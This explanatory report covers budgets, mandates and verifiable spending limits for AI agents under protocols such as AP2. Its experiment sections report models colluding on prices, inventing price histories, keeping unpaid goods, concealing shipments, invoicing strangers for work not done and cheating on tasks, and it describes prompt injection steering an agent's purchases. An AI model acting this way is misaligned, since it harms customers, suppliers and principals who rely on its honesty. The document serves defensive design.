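# Letting AI agents buy compute, data and investments within a budget

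## What it means to give an AI agent a budget

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal stated in ordinary language, works out steps towards it and carries them out by calling other software. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent with spending authority can also buy things such as a dataset, an hour on a rented computer or shares in a company. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, defines the subject by this power to create financial obligations. That definition may include a crude script with access to a payment account, but it excludes even a fluent customer-service chatbot if it cannot commit anyone's money.

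The principal is the person or organisation whose money the agent spends. A principal can control this spending in two ways. Under per-transaction approval, a person confirms each purchase before it happens. Under a delegated budget, the principal sets the amount, the purposes and the period, and the agent buys within those limits without further approval. Robinhood, a US retail broker, offers both on one virtual credit card for agents. According to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*, the customer sets a spending limit before the agent starts and can also require manual approval of every transaction.

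When a person approves each purchase, they can judge every one, but the agent can work only as fast as they answer. With a delegated budget, the principal has to decide in advance what would be acceptable, in terms clear enough for something other than the agent to enforce. The principal remains responsible for what the agent does. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* reports that Robinhood holds its customers to every trade their agents make, even one the agent made without asking.

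### From computational markets to agent accounts

Programs that pay for what they use are decades older than language models. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposed "agoric" systems, named after the Greek word for a marketplace. Owners of storage and processor time would charge programs for them, and the programs would pass the cost on to whomever they served, up to the human user. *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) designed an auction for slices of processor time in which each bid came with access to an expense account. *Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) built a working market on a network of idle workstations. The highest bidder in a sealed auction won the next slice of time and paid the second-highest bid. A task could divide its funds among subtasks but could not create new funds, and the system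 shut down any program that used more time than it had bought. Running the market used about a tenth of the machines' capacity, and the system had no defence against users who forged its currency.

Commercial clouds took up parts of this in 2009. In *Now Available* (2009), Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, introduced Auto Scaling, which let customers have their rented capacity grow and shrink automatically with demand. Seven months later, in *Announcing Amazon EC2 Spot Instances* (2009), AWS opened bidding on unused machines, which a customer kept for as long as the bid exceeded a changing price. Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues, in *The Price is (Not) Right*, call this the first large public market of its kind and date its effective end to November 2017, when Amazon stopped requiring bids. AWS now sets spot prices itself and adjusts them gradually, but Rackspace, a smaller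 cloud company, brought auctions back in 2024, according to its *History of Spot Instances*.

In all of these systems, a person had already decided the program's purpose and what it would buy. A language-model agent can also choose what to buy, and by 2026 a cloud provider, a payments company and a retail broker all supported this. AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a preview in which agents pay for online services within a per-session limit, using payment accounts from Stripe (the payments company) or Coinbase (a cryptocurrency exchange). In the same month, Robinhood (2026) let customers connect their own agents to a separate trading account. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the broker extended agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers in September, by which time more than 150,000 had opened agent accounts. The number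 of accounts is evidence of demand but doesn't show whether the agents spend well.

### A forecasting agent with $2,000 a month

Suppose a small research firm runs an agent that estimates the probability of economic and political events. The firm gives it $2,000 a month: $300 for data, $1,200 for compute (rented processing power) and $500 for a brokerage account.

The data might be price histories or shipping records, and the agent usually knows the price before it buys. Compute spending is harder to limit because the provider measures use and bills afterwards, so the agent has only an estimate of what a large simulation will cost when it starts one. The agent trades the brokerage money on its own forecasts, and $500 of shares may be worth $450 or $560 a week later. Some kinds of trade can lose more than the sum committed. The kind of control that holds data spending to $300 may therefore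 do very little to limit what the agent spends or loses with the other $1,700.

### One purchase from request to receipt

Say the agent needs a table of port traffic that a data company sells for $4. The purchase passes through six stages: request, price, authorization, payment, delivery and receipt.

The agent makes the request. It does so through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program accepts from another, so that neither side needs a web page or a button. Many agents reach APIs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. A service describes its functions in a common format, and any agent that supports the standard can then use them without a custom-built connection. With the request the agent often sends an access token, a string of characters that the service issued earlier and that does the work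 of a password. A token can carry narrow rights, such as reading prices but placing no orders, and it can expire after an hour. Anyone who copies it usually gets the same rights until then. (The word has two other meanings in this field: a unit of text that a language model processes, and a digital asset.)

The seller answers with a price. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an open standard for purchases by agents, the seller must put a digital signature on the offer, which is a value computed from the offer and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the offer and that nobody has altered it since. The permission to buy includes a hash of the offer, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash.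 The permission is therefore tied to one offer, so the agent cannot obtain approval for the $4 table and then use it on a $400 one.

Next, someone has to establish that the agent is allowed to buy. As AP2's developers point out, payment systems have generally assumed that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website, which doesn't happen when an agent makes the purchase. AP2 instead uses a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy. If a person is present, they see the exact offer and sign a closed mandate, which covers only that purchase. Otherwise, the person signs an open mandate beforehand that sets limits, and the agent later signs the closed mandate with its own key. The seller checks the offer against the limits on what the agent may buy. The credential provider, which holds the card or account details, checks the payment against the limits on paying and only then releases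 what the agent needs to pay. One company may fill several of these roles.

Payment moves the money over a payment rail, which can be a card network, a bank transfer or a stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep it at the value of a currency, usually the US dollar. Software can send it directly to a seller, which suits purchases too small to justify opening an account with that seller. The agent pays through a wallet, software that controls the funds and the keys that release them. Philips (2026), an engineer at the US firm Lead Bank, argues that the wallet should keep those keys away from the agent and check each payment against rules, then approve it, refuse it or request an extra approval. The common alternative is to give the agent a company card. Philips warns that people copy card details into scripts, and that an agent stuck in a retry loop can run up charges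 before anyone reconciles the accounts. It is easy to see how this could happen, but the piece is opinion and gives no figures on how often it does.

The seller then delivers the table. Some systems combine several stages into one exchange. With x402, a protocol for paying per web request, the seller's server answers the agent's first request with payment instructions. The agent sends a payment, an intermediary called a facilitator verifies and settles it, and the server releases the data.

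Finally, under AP2 the seller issues a receipt for the purchase and the payment processor issues one for the payment. Each receipt contains the hash of the mandate it responds to. The receipts record whether the two companies accepted or rejected the mandates, but they don't prove that the table arrived or that its figures were right. In an example from Gong, the seller therefore also signs a record of delivery, and the agent attaches the receipt to the report for which it bought the data.

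### Four questions about the same $4

A purchase like this one raises four separate questions: may the agent buy this, is there money left, did the payment go through, and was the purchase wise? People tend to treat them as one, but the answers can easily differ.

An agent may have permission to buy the port table from an approved seller at an acceptable price, but be unable to afford it because only $2 of the month's data money remains. Even if $1,100 of compute money is unspent, the agent isn't allowed to use it for data. If the connection drops after the agent pays but before confirmation arrives, the agent may assume the payment failed and pay again. The firm then buys the same table twice, even though each payment is valid on its own.

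A purchase can pass every check on permission, funds and settlement and still be unwise. The firm may already own the table, or a web page with planted instructions may have steered the agent to the most expensive of the approved sellers. Gong's list of ways to fail includes an agent that is authorized but manipulated, and one that complies with a badly designed rule. Trades are even harder to judge, because a single trade can lose money on a sound forecast or make money on a foolish one, so the firm needs a run of results first.

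| Question | Who can answer it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| May the agent buy this? | Seller, card network or wallet service | The signed mandate and the seller's offer |
| Is there money left? | Whoever keeps the running total | All earlier payments, and those still in progress |
| Did the payment go through? | Payment processor, bank or ledger | The settlement record |
| Was the purchase wise? | The principal, usually later | What the agent did with the purchase, and what else was on offer |

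### Who checks, what they check, and on what evidence

A limit is verifiable if someone other than the agent can check from evidence that the agent has kept to it, without trusting the agent's own account. Calling a limit verifiable means little without specifying who checks, what they check and what evidence they use.

The company selling the port table cannot check a rule like "no more than $300 a month on data", because it sees only its own sales. The agent can add up what it has spent, but the firm does not want to rely on the agent's account. A wallet service can check the rule against its own ledger if the agent can pay for data only through that service. Even then, the ledger shows only amounts and payees. It cannot confirm that a payment bought data, because a data company may sell consulting too. The rule "no more than $300 a month to these five sellers" is less natural but much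 easier to verify.

No verifier can check at the moment of purchase whether an agent has followed an instruction such as "Buy only data that improves the forecasts". Gong leaves simpler checks, such as whether a seller is on a list or an amount is under a cap, to ordinary rule-following software. Deciding whether an allowed seller is also appropriate takes judgement, and for that Gong proposes signed logs, thresholds for unusual behaviour and referral to a person. AP2 requires checks on mandates to run in deterministic code, which gives the same answer every time for the same input, even at a company that uses a language model for the rest of its business. Its designers treat any agent in the exchange as a potential attacker, so the checks must be ones that a persuasive message cannot sway.

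Verifying a limit also doesn't enforce it. An auditor may find in March that the agent spent $340 on data in February, but by then the extra $40 is gone. Miller and Drexler argued in 1988 that software can make rules into "genuine constraints", whereas a legal system can only penalise violations. They also found no secure way for machines that distrust each other to exchange money without a third machine, trusted by both, acting as a bank. The forecasting firm similarly needs a party outside the agent that sees each payment before it is made and can refuse it.

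## How much to let an agent spend without asking

Before the forecasting firm lets its agent buy anything without asking, it needs to know how often the agent makes bad purchases and how much more the agent spends than the job requires. The rate of bad purchases helps the firm decide which ones a person should still review, and the amount of overspending helps it set a cap on the rest. Public experiments give a rough idea of both, though most of them had the agent run a shop.

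### What happened when agents ran shops

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs restocked the shelves and acted as its wholesaler without telling it. The shop lost money. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Claudius also gave discounts to people who pressed for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind.

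Those failures came from an older model. The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent, Claudius, to research an item's price and delivery time before quoting them. Its inventory system also now showed what each item had cost. But Claudius achieved these better results while it still had no way to pay and had to check with a person before each purchase.

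Hostile customers remained a problem. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters try to break the set-up in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Andon Labs' earlier *Safety Report August 2025* found that no agent in the company's other deployments had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in.

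In 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a shop in San Francisco with two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

### Current scores

Tests in real shops are slow and hard to repeat, so most comparisons between models come from a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model gets $500 and one simulated year to run a vending machine. It finds suppliers by searching the web, orders by email and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over several runs.

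| Model | Average final balance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Early 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | August 2026 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | November 2026 |

The best score roughly doubled within the year. There is still plenty of room above it: Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, nearly four times Gemini's balance. (That is a calculation about the simulation. Nobody has measured a person doing it.)

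Claude Fable 5.2 did worse than the older Opus 5. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Fable placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discount, and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more for the same goods. It also recalled the paper behind the benchmark and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap set by the examiners. Andon Labs thinks Fable's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its poor score. Still, a principal learns less about how an agent will handle a real invoice from a test that the agent recognises.

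An agent can also reach a high balance through conduct that its principal would have to answer for. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the test in which models compete at one location. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 coordinated their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum it had suggested. The three models in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) did not collude, but they all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments.

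Other simulations point to different weaknesses. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu at Princeton University built CEO-Bench, where an agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days with $1 million in starting cash. Money leaves the account at once, but the benefits of spending it may arrive weeks later. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that a simple rule without AI beat nearly every model. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market where some agents shop for consumers and others sell for businesses. The buyers came close to the best possible outcome when search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. They also strongly favoured the first offer to arrive, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of having a better product. The models in that study are a year old, so the size of this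 effect may well have changed, but it is easy to test for by sending an agent the same offers in a different order and seeing whether it buys the same thing.

### Trials with real money

Two experiments from late 2026 let agents spend real money with little or no human help. Neither produced a profitable business.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had no revenue. They had spent about $360 on outside transactions and about $2,800 on running the models themselves, so a cap on purchases would have covered roughly a ninth of the cost. The forecasting firm has to decide whether the agent's own running costs come out of the $1,200 for compute, because they could be the largest item. One model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it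 hadn't done, which no spending limit would have prevented. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published on December 5, gave three models five businesses each. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. All 15 lost money over 77 hours. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, Faisal (2026) reports average losses of $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon, before the cost of running the models. The worst business lost $503, about half of its $1,000.

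Astra came first without selling anything. It spent just $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers who wanted to pay. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more to get them than the $698 they brought in. With only five businesses per model and just over three days of trading, the ranking could easily change in a repeat. The spending pattern is more useful than the ranking to someone setting a budget. A principal who judged the agents only by their losses would have picked Astra, which was the safest with money but close to useless.

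Agents differ even more in honesty than in business skill. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The share of runs in which an agent cheated on its task ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%.

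### Testing the agent that will do the buying

None of these experiments involved buying port statistics or renting processors. Contests in which models trade against each other are closer to the brokerage part of the budget, but their results depend heavily on luck, so the firm will have to run its own trial. The obvious way is to start by requiring approval for each transaction and recording what the reviewer would have changed.

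If the agent makes n purchases without a mistake, the firm can be about 95% confident that the agent's true error rate is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is under 2% therefore takes about 150 correct purchases in a row, or two months at 75 small data purchases a month. The firm will probably never have 150 large compute jobs to check, so its estimate for those will stay rough, and it should assume a higher rate.

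The trial should also compare the agent with a simple script, given how well a simple rule did in CEO-Bench. For the forecasting firm, the script could renew last month's datasets and always rent the cheapest adequate machine. If the agent's purchases don't lead to better forecasts than the script's, the firm has no reason to delegate the choice to the agent.

### The price above which a review pays

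Suppose a purchase costs v dollars and has probability p of being a mistake. A mistake wastes the price, except for a share r that the firm can recover, which depends on the seller's refund rules. Without a review, the expected loss is p(1 − r)v. A reviewer catches a share q of the mistakes, so a review saves p q (1 − r) v on average. If the review itself costs c, it pays for itself when the price is above

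v* = c / (p q (1 − r)).

A review that takes six minutes of a $50-an-hour employee's time costs $5. If 2% of purchases are mistakes, the reviewer catches half of them and the firm can't recover any money from a mistaken purchase, then the price above which a review pays for itself on average is v* = 5 / (0.02 × 0.5) = $500. If the firm can recover 80% of the price, v* rises to $2,500.

| Case | c | p | q | r | v* |
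|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $5 | 2% | 0.5 | 0 | $500 |
| Generous refunds | $5 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.8 | $2,500 |
| Untested agent | $5 | 10% | 0.5 | 0 | $100 |
| Inattentive reviewer | $5 | 2% | 0.1 | 0 | $2,500 |
| Second AI model as reviewer | $0.05 | 2% | 0.1 | 0 | $25 |

With the starting assumptions, the $4 port table needs no review and a $600 simulation does. The numbers are illustrative, but the formula shows what a principal has to estimate. The firm can easily estimate p from the trial, and it can estimate q by slipping purchases it knows to be bad into the queue and counting how many the reviewer stops.

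A model can review a purchase for a few cents, as in the last row of the table. Even a weak reviewer can be worth five cents on a $30 purchase, but it shouldn't replace a person on a $600 one, because it is likely to miss the mistakes the first model is prone to make. Anthropic tried something similar in the second phase of its shop, where an AI "CEO" had to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the CEO tripled the number of refunds and granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The CEO ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and Anthropic concluded that the two shared many of the same blind spots.

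The formula leaves out two costs of reviewing. One is delay, which the firm can add to c. If waiting for an answer costs $10 in lost work, the threshold in the first row rises from $500 to $1,500. The other is that reviewers refuse some good purchases. Say a good purchase is worth 20% more to the firm than its price, and the reviewer wrongly refuses one in twenty of them. The firm then loses about 0.98 cents per dollar of purchases reviewed, while catching mistakes saves it 1 cent. That leaves about 0.02 cents per dollar to pay for the reviewer's time, which raises the threshold from $500 to $25,000.

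A trade or a contract can cost the firm more than it pays at the start, so for these v should be the most the firm could lose rather than the price. The threshold should also apply to the combined value of related purchases. Otherwise an agent that splits a $600 order into two of $300 stays under the threshold, whether or not anyone intended that.

### Should a person approve every purchase anyway?

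Some researchers would object to deciding this with a formula. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people hand over, the greater the risk to them. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US warning computers reported incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by cross-checking other systems. If errors are rare, unforeseeable and occasionally disastrous, a principal learns very little from an average like p, and the best protection is a person who understands the context.

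Anthropic's shop provides a small example in favour of human review. An engineer asked Claudius to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to go ahead, but another employee happened to know that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and the deal was dropped. It is hard to see which automatic check would have caught this, because people are unlikely to write a rule for such an obscure law in advance.

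However, Mitchell and colleagues oppose systems with no effective human control and favour agents that leave people some control. An agent with a capped budget, a list of permitted sellers and a person who can withdraw its authority is one such agent. Their argument supports keeping people in charge of what the agent may do, but it doesn't show that someone must confirm each purchase of a $4 table.

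Evidence about how people behave when they have to confirm things all day complicates that further step. Much of it comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about possible drug interactions. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so that range doesn't prove carelessness. Similarly, a reviewer who approves 98% of an agent's purchases may be doing a perfect job if 2% are bad. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) offers better evidence of fatigue itself. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

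People also tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience with AI agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching for trouble, which is roughly what a principal has to do after delegating a budget. The comparison is limited, because code edits are usually easier to undo than payments.

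In any case, reviewing small purchases costs far more than it saves. If the firm spends its $300 for data on 75 tables at $4 each, reviewing all of them costs $375 and, under the starting assumptions, prevents $3 of losses. So many reviews may also tire the reviewer and make the important reviews worse. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.2 as a result, checking a $600 simulation saves $2.40 on average instead of $6, which is less than the check costs.

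Approval is also slow. Someone who works 40 hours a week is away for the other 128, so a request that arrives at a random time has about a three in four chance of having to wait. In Andon Labs' test with real businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for human help even though the rules allowed none.

On this evidence, requiring approval for every purchase makes sense during the trial but not permanently for an agent that makes many small purchases. After the trial, the firm should require approval only for purchases above v*, the first purchase from any new seller, and any purchase that creates an obligation beyond the price. Mitchell and colleagues' worry about rare disasters still applies to the purchases nobody reviews, so the cap has to address it.

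### Setting the cap

Economists have studied a version of this problem with a manager as the agent. In *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Holmström considers a principal who knows less than the agent about what a situation requires and can only choose which decisions the agent may take. The principal can't use bonuses or fines to align the agent's wishes with their own, an assumption that fits AI agents rather well.

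Suppose the firm needs between 0 and M dollars of compute in a month, with every amount equally likely. The agent sees how much is needed but always prefers to spend b dollars more, perhaps to run an extra simulation to be safe or rent a faster machine than the job requires. Overspending and underspending by the same amount are equally bad for the firm, and the harm grows with the square of that amount.

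Under a cap c, the agent spends the need plus b whenever that fits, and otherwise spends exactly c. The cap therefore matters only in months when the need is at least c − b. Raising it by a dollar helps in those months where the true need is above c and hurts in those where it is below. The best cap balances the two, so it equals the average need in the months when it binds:

c = E[need | need ≥ c − b].

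Since every need up to M is equally likely, the average over the range from c − b to M is its midpoint, (c − b + M)/2. Setting c equal to this gives c = M − b. (The result holds as long as b is no more than half of M. If the agent is more biased than that, the firm does best to fix the amount at M/2 and leave no discretion.)

If the firm's compute needs never exceed $1,400 and the agent tends to overspend by $200, the best cap is $1,200, which is the compute budget in the example. This cap is below the largest possible need, so the agent will run short in some months. The firm accepts these shortages because the cap also reduces overspending in other months.

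Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, solved the case where all needs are equally likely. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal Delegation*, showed more generally when a simple cap beats every other rule the principal could set, including rules that forbid some middle range of amounts. A simple cap is best in the forecasting firm's case.

If the firm ignored the agent and spent a fixed $700 every month, it would miss the true need by about $404 (the square root of the average squared miss). Letting the agent spend freely reduces the miss to $200, and adding the $1,200 cap reduces it to $180. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from letting the agent respond to what the month requires. In five months out of seven, the agent never reaches the cap and overspends by the full $200, which only better instructions or a better agent would fix.

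The firm has to estimate both inputs from the trial, and b is harder to estimate. It is negative if the agent underspends. GPT-6.2 Astra hardly spent anything on its businesses, and a cap can't correct that. Claude Fable 5.2 advertised heavily in the same test but ordered too little stock in the vending simulation. The same model may therefore overspend on one kind of purchase and underspend on another, so the firm should estimate b separately for data and compute.

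The result also depends on the assumption that all needs are equally likely. Suppose instead that needs follow an exponential distribution with an average of $500, so most months are cheap but there is no firm upper limit. Then the average need in the months when the cap binds is c − 200 + 500, which is $300 above the cap wherever the firm sets it. The equation has no solution, and by this reasoning the firm should set no cap at all. Few principals would accept that conclusion, and they are right to reject it for reasons outside the model.

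### When someone else is steering the agent

The theory assumes an agent that tends to spend slightly too much, which may not hold when an attacker controls the agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as though they came from its principal. The attacker has no reason to stop at $200 over the real need, so it is sensible to assume that the agent will spend everything it can. A review threshold doesn't help much, because the attacker can keep each purchase below it.

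How likely this is depends a great deal on the model. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, the two most resistant models, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even the lower rates are a concern for an agent that reads web pages all day, and an attacker may try more than 15 times.

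The most the firm can bear to lose in one attack, L, sets a second upper bound on the cap, so the cap should be the smaller of M − b and L. With L at $800, the compute cap falls from $1,200 to $800. This lower cap would often be too small, because with needs spread evenly up to $1,400, the true need exceeds $800 in 43% of months.

Releasing the money in smaller instalments is usually better. The firm could keep $1,200 as the monthly total and make $300 available each week. If someone notices an attack within a week, the firm loses at most $300, or $600 if a new instalment arrives during the attack. If the whole $1,200 is released monthly, an attack that begins on the last evening of the month can reach two months' money, or $2,400, by the next morning. A $600 simulation is more than a week's instalment, but it needs a person's approval anyway, and that person can release the extra money at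 the same time. These limits assume that the cap takes effect on time, but late billing data can let spending on compute run past it.

### Choosing between kinds of limit

A principal can limit the size of each purchase, the total spent in a period, the number of purchases, or which sellers the agent can pay, and these limits fail in different ways.

| Limit | What it holds down | What gets past it |
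|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | The loss on any one payment | Many small payments, or one order in several pieces |
| Per period | The total until the next period begins | The whole amount in the first minute |
| Number of purchases | Retry loops and other runaway repetition | A few large payments |
| Approved payees | Payments to strangers | Bad or overpriced goods from an approved seller |

A limit on the number of purchases is weak alone, but combined with a limit on the size of each purchase, it caps daily spending. For data, the firm might allow five purchases a day of at most $15 each, from five named sellers, within the $300 monthly budget. The agent could lose no more than $75 a day, so even a fully compromised agent would need four days to use up the budget. Someone who checks the account every morning has a fair chance of stopping it after the first day.

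The payee list protects the money for data better than the money for compute. An attacker who wants cash gains little from an agent that can pay only five data companies, unless the attacker controls one of them or the list includes a marketplace where anyone can sell. With compute, the attacker may want to use the processors themselves, which the agent can rent from the approved provider at the normal price. Every payment then looks legitimate, so the firm has to rely on the instalments.

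All four limits apply only to payments, so an agent can stay within them and still commit the firm to far more. The onion contract would have cost Anthropic's shop nothing on the day it was made, but the shop had agreed to pay the difference if the market price in January was above $0.65 a pound. At $2 a pound, it would have owed $540 on the contract's 400 pounds. Andon Labs' founders signed the largest commitment of this kind themselves, a three-year lease on Luna's shop that comes to $270,000, nearly three times the agent's whole budget. The forecasting firm should likewise not let its agent sign subscriptions, credit agreements or anything else with payments due later. When a person approves such a commitment, the firm should count it at its full cost.

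## Writing spending authority that a machine can check

The forecasting firm wants its agent to spend at most $15 on any one dataset and $300 a month in total, and to buy only from five named sellers. Software can apply a limit only if someone has turned it into a test on data the software can read, such as a price, a date or a seller's identifier. A manager could give an employee a looser instruction, such as to buy what the forecasts need within reason, and expect the employee to work out the rest.

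The open standard AP2 requires anyone who adds a new type of limit to give it a unique name, define its data format and specify the steps for evaluating it. "No more than $15" easily meets these requirements. Nobody can write the evaluation steps for "within reason", so the firm has to replace it with amounts and counts. It replaces "what the forecasts need" with the list of sellers, which is only a rough substitute.

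### Who drafts, signs and checks

AP2 divides a purchase among five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant (the seller), the credential provider that holds the payment details, the merchant payment processor, and the trusted surface. The processor collects the money after checking that the credential it receives belongs to this purchase. The trusted surface is a screen on which a person reads and approves a mandate.

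The trusted surface must run entirely without a language model, whereas the merchant, credential provider and processor need deterministic code only for their checks.

The agent works out what the user wants, drafts the limits in the mandate and sends it to the trusted surface for approval. A person in a hurry could then approve a ceiling of $1,500 when they meant $15, and the protocol can't catch the error later. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists the security requirements for an AP2 system. One is that verifiers enforce the limits in a mandate, but the paper explicitly makes no assumption that those limits express what the user wanted. For a standing budget, the firm can avoid this error by having a person set the numbers in a template and rejecting any draft that differs from it.

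AP2 allows two ways of signing. The trusted surface can sign with a credential that an outside issuer, such as a bank, has given the user. Or the company that provides the agent can sign with its own key once the user has agreed, but then every verifier has to trust that company. A small firm that builds its own agent will probably need a credential from an outside issuer, because a data seller has no particular reason to trust the firm's signature.

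### Tying a mandate to one agent and one purchase

The permission is split into two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent pays and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. Both kinds of mandate have an open and a closed form.

An open mandate must contain the agent's public key, and only the holder of the matching secret key can sign a closed mandate under it. Someone who copies the open mandate therefore can't use it. The key doesn't help if an attacker is steering the agent's decisions, because the agent then signs the attacker's purchase with its genuine key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests placing deterministic code between the model and the key to check each closed mandate before signing it. The firm should follow this suggestion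 because it lets the firm run its own check before any other company sees the purchase.

The hash that ties a permission to one offer appears in both closed mandates, so it also ties the payment to the purchase. Each closed mandate also contains the hash of the open mandate above it.

The agent can show a verifier only part of the mandate. With selective disclosure, the signed document contains a hash in place of each entry that the agent may withhold, such as the name of a seller. To reveal an entry, the agent sends the text and a random value that went into the hash. The verifier recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed one. The random value prevents a seller from discovering its competitors' names by hashing guesses and comparing the results with the signed hashes.

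In this way, the merchant can confirm that it is on the firm's list without learning who else is. Unless it processes its own payments, it also doesn't see the $15 ceiling, which is in the payment mandate. Withholding an entry from a list of permitted sellers only shortens the list, so the agent can't widen its authority this way. Hiding an entry from a list of forbidden sellers would widen it, so if the firm added such a list, it would have to make sure that the agent could not hide any entries.

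### The payment constraints

AP2 calls each limit in an open mandate a constraint. Version 0.2 defines eight for payments, and a purchase must satisfy every one in the mandate.

| Constraint | A payment passes if | Does the verifier need the history? |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | The amount is between the minimum and maximum, in the same currency | No |
| Allowed payees | The seller is on the list | No |
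| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list | No |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment is on the list | No |
| Execution date | The payment date falls within the window | No |
| Reference | The purchase belongs to a particular open checkout mandate | No |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the number of uses is within the maximum | Yes |
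| Budget | This amount plus all earlier amounts is no more than the maximum | Yes |

A verifier can test the first six using only the mandate and the purchase. For recurrence and budget, some party also has to keep a record of what the agent did before, and AP2 doesn't specify which one. In 2026, EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for card payments, released for public comment a draft framework that would give the companies in a payment a shared record for this purpose.

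A verifier must treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. It can then return an error that sends the purchase back to a person for direct approval. This is the safe choice, but if the firm invents a constraint that no seller's software supports, the agent can't buy anything on its own.

The recurrence constraint cannot directly express the firm's other data limit of five purchases a day. A frequency of "daily" means one use a day. "On demand" allows any spacing, and the maximum then applies to the whole life of the mandate. The firm could sign a new mandate every morning for five purchases and $75, but 31 of those would authorize $2,325 in a month. Five parallel mandates would keep to both limits if each allowed one purchase a day and had a budget of $60. But splitting the budget this way can leave amounts too small to use. With $3 left in each mandate, the agent has $15 but can't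 buy a $4 table.

It isn't entirely clear whether AP2 permits this. According to one passage, agents should not present another open mandate until they have received a rejection for the previous one, which, taken literally, would rule out any repeated use. Aviv and colleagues read the recurrence and budget constraints as an exception to that rule. The firm should ask its credential provider which reading its software follows.

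### A mandate for $300 of data

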